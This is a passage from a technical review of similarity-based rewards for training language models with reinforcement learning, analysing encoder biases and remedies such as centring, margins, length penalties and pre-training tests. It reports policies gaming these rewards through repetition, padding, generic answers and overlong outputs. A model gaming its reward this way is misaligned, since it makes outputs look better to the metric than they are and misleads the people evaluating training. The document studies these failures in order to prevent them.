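| Trained policy | 0.30 | 45.3 | 0.37 | 33.0 |
| Real documents | 0.28 | 51.0 | 0.52 | 47.0 |

Training made the texts much more useful, but higher similarity does not explain the gain well. For chat logs, Aug-PE lowered the mean similarity and still raised accuracy by more than 9 points. The trained policy's chat logs were slightly more similar to the real logs than the real logs were to each other, yet they were clearly less useful than the real ones.

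The reward for these long texts had two additional terms, one comparing how much the words in different speaking turns overlapped and the other comparing turn lengths. Some or all of the improvement could come from these terms, since chat logs and transcripts have a distinctive structure. The advantage over Aug-PE on transcripts was also small, and with the most privacy noise Aug-PE had the higher GPT-2 accuracy, 34.0% against 33.4%.

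The researchers removed the prompt check only in the experiment with short abstracts, so the long-text runs do not show what a policy would do if rewarded only by an embedding score. They also used an average over many documents, whereas most embedding rewards use one reference per prompt.

A direct test would train the same policy on references of about 200, 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, with plain cosine similarity as the reward. It would track output length throughout training and have people rate the outputs. If the length effect matters as much as encoder measurements suggest, the outputs should grow or lose focus more when the references are longer.

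### Which predicted exploits have appeared

The studies support some predictions about embedding rewards much better than others.

| Predicted behaviour | Evidence from training |
|---|---|
| Longer output | Wieting and colleagues observed it with a plain cosine reward, mostly through repeated words |
| Generic output | The abstracts from Xu and colleagues are consistent with it; Yan and colleagues observed an extreme form with a different kind of metric |
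| Unrelated padding to raise similarity | No clear case in these runs |
| Unrelated text to raise diversity | *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* observed it |
| Shorter output to raise diversity | No clear case in these runs |
| Careless writing late in a text or beyond the context window | These runs did not test for it |
| False statements in nearly the right words | These runs did not isolate it |

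Readers easily notice the exploits in the first two rows, where a translation repeats itself or many outputs are the same. A false number or a careless final paragraph is harder to spot, especially if the researchers measure success with another similarity score. The bottom rows therefore reflect a lack of tests as well as a lack of observed failures.

Several reward designs would also have hidden such errors. *Shaping Explanations* gave a separate point for the right answer, so a policy that chose the wrong answer lost more reward than it could easily regain through similar wording. There was no comparable penalty for an error within the explanation.

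*Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (2026) checks facts more directly when it trains models to answer questions about images. It combines three scores for each output:

$$S = \alpha S_s + (1-\alpha)\,[\beta S_f + (1-\beta) S_e]$$

S_s is the cosine with the correct answer, S_f measures whether the two texts support or contradict each other, and S_e measures how many named entities they share. The constants α and β are weights. The reward is +1 if S exceeds a threshold and -1 otherwise.

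With both weights at 0.5, a contradictory answer might have a cosine of 0.95, a consistency score of 0 and an entity score of 1. Its total would be 0.725, so a threshold of 0.8 would reject it, whereas a reward based on the cosine alone would accept it.

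## Corrections to the encoder and to the reward

A correction helps an embedding reward only if it changes how outputs for the same prompt compare. Some well-known corrections change the scores but not that comparison, and others create new ways to earn reward without writing better text. Most corrections fix one fault and leave the others in place.

### Sharper attention

Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in PLM-based Models*, propose a remedy called TempScale, which follows from their account of attention as a low-pass filter. An attention layer converts a score for each pair of tokens into weights. TempScale first divides the scores by a temperature τ below 1:

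$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\tau\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Without τ, the fraction is the ordinary score. If a token has scores of 1 and 0 for two others, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at the usual τ of 1, and 0.88 and 0.12 at a τ of 0.5. With a lower τ, each token averages over fewer others, so the tokens keep more of their differences.

The gains are small, with an average relative improvement across five encoders of 0.94% over all tasks and 1.10% on four long-document tasks from LongEmbed. The encoder that gained most, a version of E5 with a window of about 4,000 tokens, improved its average score from 48.83 to 49.55. The researchers chose each encoder's temperature based on its performance on one of the tasks, so the reported gains may be slightly too high.

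TempScale improved the ranking of some long documents. On a collection of scientific claims, lowering τ to 0.8 moved the longest relevant documents from an average rank of 66.8 to 38.9 under E5. But it hardly changed the baseline similarity of short texts. Random sentences from three collections had average cosines of 0.910, 0.871 and 0.888 before the change and 0.910, 0.874 and 0.890 after.

The method needs no training, but it requires access to the encoder's attention layers, so it cannot be used with models available only through a paid interface. An embedding reward that used it would still favour generic text and overlook small errors.

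### Training on repeated and longer texts

LA(SER)³, a method from Xiao and colleagues, trains encoders to ignore repetition. It pairs each sentence with the same sentence repeated a random number of times, up to 256 tokens, and uses contrastive training to make the two embeddings more similar.

A small MiniLM network trained on a million Wikipedia sentences, each paired with itself unrepeated, had an average search score of 0.126 over 14 collections, on a scale from 0 to 1. Varying the number of times sentences were repeated, with a limit of 256 tokens, raised the score to 0.182. Repeating every sentence exactly twice gave only 0.152. Varied repetition with a limit of 64 tokens gave 0.178, so most of the gain came from the variation and not from the longer texts.

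The method was less reliable on web passages. The score rose from 0.118 to 0.127 when the researchers repeated the first sentence of each passage, but fell from 0.113 to 0.101 when they repeated a random sentence. All these scores are low because the training used no labelled pairs, and Xiao and colleagues did not test whether the gains remain after the supervised training that good encoders receive.

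Ignoring repetition would solve only part of the length problem. Gao and colleagues found that mixed content concentrates embeddings more than repetition does, so a policy could still gain by adding digressions. The method also repeats whole sentences, whereas the translation systems of Wieting and colleagues raised their reward by repeating individual words.

A more direct remedy is to train the encoder on documents as long as the outputs it will score. However, long texts take up more memory, so fewer fit in each batch, which gives the encoder fewer texts to learn to tell apart. When Xiao and colleagues doubled the batch from 64 to 128 texts, the average score of a larger BERT encoder rose from 0.248 to 0.259. Training on long documents also cannot prevent dilution, because one vector still has to represent everything in the text.

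### Removing the shared direction

Since most encoders add a shared part to every embedding, an obvious correction is to take it out. Ren and colleagues tested two ways of doing this without further training. One subtracts the average embedding μ from every embedding e and scales the result back to length 1. The other removes whatever part of e lies along the direction of μ, written μ̂, and then rescales:

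$$\frac{e-\mu}{\|e-\mu\|} \qquad\qquad \frac{e-(e\cdot\hat\mu)\,\hat\mu}{\|e-(e\cdot\hat\mu)\,\hat\mu\|}$$

Projection, the second method, is less sensitive than subtraction to errors in the estimated average. If the estimate has the right direction but is 10% too short, subtraction leaves a tenth of the shared part in every embedding, while projection removes all of it.

Projection clearly improved classification for 29 of 38 encoders and clearly worsened it for none. In search, it helped 22 and harmed four, and five models from the Snowflake family accounted for about four-fifths of the total gain. The table gives the change in average benchmark score, in percentage points, for five encoders that the researchers studied more closely.

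| Encoder | Length of average embedding | Subtraction | Projection | Whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | +0.59 | +0.62 | -5.18 |
| Snowflake-m | 0.76 | +0.40 | +0.69 | -0.64 |
| bge-base-v1.5 | 0.59 | +0.22 | +0.23 | -1.79 |
| nomic-v1 | 0.59 | +0.08 | +0.08 | -0.70 |
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.19 | +0.03 | -0.05 | -0.64 |

Whitening goes further and rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction. It made all five encoders worse, probably because it magnifies directions in which texts hardly differ, where much of the variation may be noise. Ren and colleagues tested only one form of whitening and advise against using it untuned. Removing a single direction takes little compute by comparison, since it requires one pass over a sample of texts.

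Neither method removes the length effect. When Liu and Shu subtracted the average embedding from their DeBERTa embeddings of Reddit comments and rescaled the results, the average cosine was 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 words and 0.321 at 150 words. Very short and very long comments each lay in a separate region, away from the overall average embedding. For a reward, the average embedding to subtract should therefore come from texts of the same kind and length as the outputs.

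Rescaling can also reverse a real difference. Liu and Shu re-embedded 293 short stories from an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which writers who had seen an idea from an AI model wrote stories that were more alike. With uncorrected embeddings, all three encoders also rated the AI-assisted stories as more alike. After subtraction and rescaling, all three rated them as less alike. The AI-assisted stories were closer to the average, so subtracting it left shorter remainders, and rescaling magnified the small differences between them.

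A centred reward would have the same weakness for typical outputs. Suppose a harmless change of wording moves an embedding sideways by 0.05. This turns a remainder of length 0.9 by about 3 degrees, but it turns a remainder of length 0.1 by about 27 degrees, which could change the reward a great deal.

### Thresholds and calibrated scores

A reward designer can also leave the embeddings alone and change the score, for example with the thresholded reward of the Tibetan study, *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*:

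$$R = \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}$$

for a cosine s above the threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. The researchers set τ at roughly the similarity that the policy reached after its brief supervised training, so that reinforcement learning would concentrate on improving adequate outputs.

If every output in a group passes the threshold and similarity is the only reward, this rescaling doesn't change the advantages under GRPO. With a threshold of 0.6, for example, cosines of 0.84, 0.80, 0.76 and 0.72 become rewards of 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30. The formula multiplies both the distances from the mean and the standard deviation by 2.5, so the advantages are still 1.34, 0.45, -0.45 and -1.34, and any bias in the original cosines remains.

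A threshold does matter when only some of a group's outputs fall below it. With a threshold of 0.78, the rewards would be 0.27, 0.09, 0 and 0, and the advantages 1.63, 0, -0.82 and -0.82. The policy would no longer learn from the difference between the two worst outputs. If all four fell below the threshold, the group would produce no update, which protects against learning from noise but wastes the samples.

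Rescaling also changes the weight of the similarity score relative to any other terms in the reward. With a threshold of 0.6, a difference of 0.1 in cosine similarity becomes a difference of 0.25 in reward.

Tacheny's calibration, which converts each encoder's cosines to a human rating scale, also keeps the outputs in the same order. It can change the advantages a little, because a curved function stretches some parts of the scale more than others, but a padded output with the highest cosine in its group will still have the highest reward.

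Calibration is more useful for choosing a cut-off. Tacheny measured the share of sentence pairs scoring above 0.8 that people had also rated 0.8 or higher. With raw cosines, the share was 30% for e5-base and 73% for all-mpnet-base. After calibration, it was between 79% and 86% for all six encoders. Calibration requires a set of rated pairs (Tacheny used 5,749). The rated texts should resemble the policy's outputs, since a curve fitted to single sentences does not account for the higher baseline of long texts.

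### Subtracting similarity to an average text

The reward in *Shaping Explanations* subtracts similarity to an average text to discourage generic answers. If the embeddings of the output, the reference and the average text (u, g and v) all have length 1, the reward without its factor of 4 is

$$u\cdot g - u\cdot v = u\cdot(g-v)$$

The reward is highest when u points in the direction of g - v, not in the direction of the reference. If c is the cosine between the reference and the average text, the maximum reward is √(2 - 2c), and the vector that reaches it has a cosine of only √((1 - c)/2) with the reference. The table shows the result for c = 0.81.

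| Output | Cosine with the reference | Cosine with the average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the reference | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| The average text | 0.81 | 1 | -0.19 |
| An atypical text | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| The best possible vector | 0.31 | -0.31 | 0.62 |

The subtraction penalizes generic text, but it also rewards the policy for writing less typically than the reference. Ordinary text is unlikely to reach the vector with the highest reward, because an encoder with a high baseline gives nearly every text a high cosine with the average. The policy can still move partway toward that vector, as in the third row, perhaps by using odd phrasing or rare words.

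This may not have happened in *Shaping Explanations*, where language-model judges preferred the resulting explanations. The policy had already learned the format of good explanations from supervised training, and a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 discouraged it from drifting far. *Shaping Explanations* acknowledges that a policy might exploit the reward in unforeseen ways.

Subtracting only half of the second cosine reduces the problem. The copy then scores 0.60 and the average text 0.31, while the best possible vector scores 0.66 and has a cosine of 0.90 with the reference. However, this also weakens the penalty for generic text.

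Centring avoids the problem altogether. It subtracts the average embedding m from both the output and the reference before taking the cosine:

$$\cos(u-m,\; g-m)$$

Here m keeps its original length, which is below 1. A copy of the reference gets the maximum reward of 1, and no other embedding does, because a ray from m, which lies inside the unit sphere, through g crosses the sphere only once. An output whose embedding points in the average direction gets about 0 against a typical reference. Projection also gives the copy a reward of 1, but it gives the same reward to any output whose embedding differs from the reference's only in how much of the shared direction it contains.

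Centring therefore seems the better choice when typical outputs are not too close to the average. It takes almost no computation because m is computed only once. However, it remains sensitive to small changes, and this sensitivity reversed the result for the short stories.

Rewards that don't use embeddings can have the same fault and a similar remedy. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that a policy rewarded for its own confidence collapsed towards predictable text with little content. They instead rewarded the information gain of a specialist model relative to a generalist one, adding a correction that depends on probability.

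### The margin over other references

Another correction also compares the output with the references for other prompts. The reward is the output's cosine similarity to the reference for its own prompt minus its average cosine similarity to the other references. Features that all the references share then add little to the reward.

This margin also removes the incentive to pad. The table uses the earlier averaging model and Jina AI's average cosine of 0.343 between unrelated abstracts. In each case, the padding is one unrelated passage as long as the answer.

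| Output | Right reference | Other references | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak answer | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Weak answer with padding | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Good answer | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Good answer with padding | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

Padding raises the plain cosine of the weak answer but lowers its margin. The other references should resemble the right one in length, format and broad subject, because otherwise the policy could get a large margin just by staying on topic.

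An average margin has a milder form of the overshoot described above, because subtracting the average cosine with many references is the same as subtracting u · m. If the baseline similarity is S, the vector that maximizes the margin for a typical reference has a cosine of √(1 - S) with that reference. This cosine is 0.95 for a baseline of 0.1 but only 0.5 for a baseline of 0.75, so the margin works better with encoders that have a low baseline.

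A reward based on rank would avoid the overshoot. It could be the share of other references whose cosine with the output is lower than the right reference's. A copy of the right reference would score 1, and a fixed generic answer would score about 0.5 on average. However, once the right reference has the highest cosine, the reward cannot rise further, so it would stop distinguishing good answers from excellent ones. None of the training runs described earlier used this reward. Either version adds little computation, because the reference embeddings can be stored and reused.

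### Controlling for length

A designer can estimate the length effect and subtract it. Liu and Shu did this with the random comments of matching length from their Reddit study. Under DeBERTa, conservatives and liberals appeared to differ by 3.96 standard deviations of the monthly scores. Subtracting the part that the random comments predicted reduced the difference to 0.59. Comparing only comments in the same fifth of the length distribution instead reduced it from 3.96 to 1.09.

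A reward can be corrected for length with a table of average cosines between the references and unrelated texts of each length. The corrected reward is the output's cosine minus the table entry for its length. In Jina AI's measurements, a reference abstract had an average cosine of 0.276 with unrelated sentences and 0.343 with unrelated abstracts. A one-sentence output with a cosine of 0.50 would therefore get a reward of 0.224, slightly more than the 0.207 for an abstract-length output with a cosine of 0.55.

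The table has to be built with the encoder and kind of text being scored, since Liu and Shu found that similarity rose with length in some cases and fell in others. Broad length classes may also leave some of the length effect in the scores. *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026) compares only comments in the same fifth by length, and its corrected scores for one group still had a correlation of 0.60 with average length, partly because both fell over the period. The table also describes ordinary texts, and a policy might find unusually generic ones that score above the average for their length.

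A length penalty is simpler because it needs no measurements. Wieting and colleagues penalized any difference in length from the reference. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model describing people's feelings learned to list many emotion words, because every extra word gave it another chance to match the correct answer. The researchers multiplied the reward by a length penalty and tested three degrees of strictness.

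Some tasks have no single right length. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) gives the full reward for length to any output within a target range and a smaller reward to outputs outside it. If the range is 800 to 1,000 tokens and the maximum length is 2,000, an output of 1,500 tokens earns half the reward. The method calculates separate advantages for length, writing quality and format before averaging them, so that no part dominates because of its scale. A similarity score added to this average would therefore count as much as the other parts even when it barely differs between outputs.

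*What to Edit Next* (2026), which trains a model to suggest further edits to an image, sets a larger length allowance for suggestions about a particular object or region because they need to name it.

All these penalties control the length of the text but not its content, so a policy that must write 900 tokens can still fill half of them with generalities.

### Comparing passages or tokens

Splitting the output and the reference into short passages keeps the encoder from cutting off the ending or giving extra weight to the opening of the whole output. Using passages of similar length also reduces the length effect.

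Scoring matching sentences separately also makes small errors easier to detect. In the earlier example, negating one sentence in a paragraph of ten lowered the cosine by about 0.0004. The same error lowers the reward by 0.002 if the reward is the average cosine over matching sentences, and by 0.02 if it is the lowest cosine among them. A harmless rewording may still lower the reward by more than that.

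Where a text is split also matters. Gao and colleagues built a splitter that divides a text according to how much its meaning shifts, and report strong improvements over standard splitters.

The rule for matching passages also creates incentives. A reward based only on the best match to each reference passage measures recall, so it doesn't penalize extra output, such as the surplus critiques in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. A reward based on F1 does, because F1 combines recall with precision, the share of the output that matches. If a reference has four passages and an output matches all four but adds four others, recall is 1, precision is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

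F1 did not prevent repetition in that study, so the researchers told the model that compared the critiques to check first for repeated arguments. For embeddings, a simple safeguard is to let each reference passage match only one output passage.

*What to Edit Next* bases its diversity reward on the highest similarity between any two suggestions in a set, because an average would dilute the effect of one repeated pair. In a set of eight suggestions, that pair is only one of 28.

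Token-by-token scores avoid pooling, but there is weaker evidence that they work as rewards. As a reward, BERTScore made Li and colleagues' smaller model much worse, and Edy and colleagues found a strong bias towards long passages in a search model that matched tokens. Passage scores give an output the same reward whether or not its argument is in a sensible order, unless the reward also checks order. Passage scores also require more calls to the encoder, although each call is short.

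### Factual checks, trained scorers and judges

No adjustment to the cosine can recover a difference that the encoder barely represents, such as a wrong number, so a reward that has to detect such errors needs a separate check. For some tasks, the check can be a simple rule that compares names, dates or the final answer with the reference.

The Tibetan study describes its language check as a hard constraint, but it adds the result to 1.5 times the similarity score. An output in mixed languages with a rescaled similarity of 0.9 receives 1.35, while one in the right language with a similarity of 0.2 receives 1.30. The policy can therefore make up for a failed check with higher similarity. A gate, which sets the whole reward to zero after a failed check, prevents this. Xu and colleagues used such a gate for outputs that did not follow the prompt. If every output in a group fails the gate, the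 group produces no update, so the policy must already be able to pass some of the time.

A trained scorer such as PrefBERT can replace the cosine. PrefBERT takes the reference and the output together as input, so its attention can compare a number in one with a number in the other, whereas an encoder has to compress each text before the comparison. With only 150 million parameters, PrefBERT takes little compute to run. But a trained scorer needs rated examples and can fail in its own ways, as when the universal hotel review scored well on BLEURT.

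Language models can judge quality without a reference, but many reward models and judges score longer texts higher. The policy that Li and colleagues trained with GRM-llama-3B as the reward wrote such long outputs that training took ten hours longer than with the other rewards. *Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that reward models for creative writing also give higher scores to stories followed by explanations or praise of the story. The table gives average lengths, probably in tokens.

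| Training | Whole response | Unneeded explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 1,251 | 125 |
| Reward model that outputs a single number | 1,872 | 417 |
| Reward model that generates a written assessment | 1,292 | 58 |

The last two rows also differ in the training algorithm, so the type of reward model may not explain the whole difference. In *Shaping Explanations*, the language-model judge cost much more than the embedding reward and gave less consistent results from run to run.

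It is probably safer to have a judge answer a narrow pass/fail question than give overall ratings. A question such as "Does the answer give the same revenue figure as the reference?" leaves the judge little room to favor long answers. The embedding score can then rank the outputs that pass, although its faults still affect that ranking.

### A test before training

A designer can check for most of these faults before training by altering a few of the policy's outputs and rescoring them. These outputs should cover the full range of lengths that training will allow.

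| Test | What to score | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated references | Each output against the references for other prompts | Scores are close to those for the right reference |
| Generic answer | One vague text against every reference | It scores about as well as the policy's real outputs |
| Padding | Each output with general or unrelated sentences added | The score rises |
| Truncation | Each output without its last third | The score hardly falls |
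| Shuffling | Each output with its sentences in random order | The score hardly falls |
| Negation | Each output with one main claim reversed or one number changed | The score falls less than after a harmless paraphrase |

Under GRPO, the effect of a change in score depends on the spread of scores within the group. If the scores of eight outputs for a prompt typically have a standard deviation of 0.02, padding that adds 0.01 to an output's score raises its advantage by about 0.5. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the same padding would raise it by only about 0.05.

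A small test of this kind predicted the effect of training in *What to Edit Next*, where the reward came from a model that estimates which suggestions users will click. The researchers wrote ten pairs of suggestions; both versions in a pair asked for the same edit, but one had unnecessary words. The longer version scored higher in all ten pairs, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand tries. Training on that reward alone then lengthened the average suggestion from 11.9 to 17.0 characters, again by adding unnecessary words.

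The Tibetan study checked its encoder with sentence pairs that ranged from unrelated to equivalent, and the scores followed the intended order. This check is worth doing, but it covers ordinary texts, and training can push a policy toward unusual texts that the encoder scores incorrectly. Liu and Shu recommend repeating tests with several encoders.

Tests on early outputs can miss exploits that the policy discovers later, so the designer should repeat them on new outputs during training. The designer should also have people rate a sample of outputs for held-out prompts, or measure success at the actual task. If the reward keeps rising while these results stay flat or fall, training should stop. A language-model judge is not enough, because it may have the same length bias as the reward.

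Simple statistics can give an earlier warning, but one alone may miss the problem. Li and colleagues measured the share of two-word phrases that each model repeated. It was 4.2% for the model with the overlong answers, slightly below the starting model's 4.7%, so only answer length revealed the fault. For the model trained on ROUGE-L, length hardly changed but repetition rose to 8.6%. A third useful measure is the average similarity between outputs for different prompts, which would rise if the policy began giving the same answer to every prompt.
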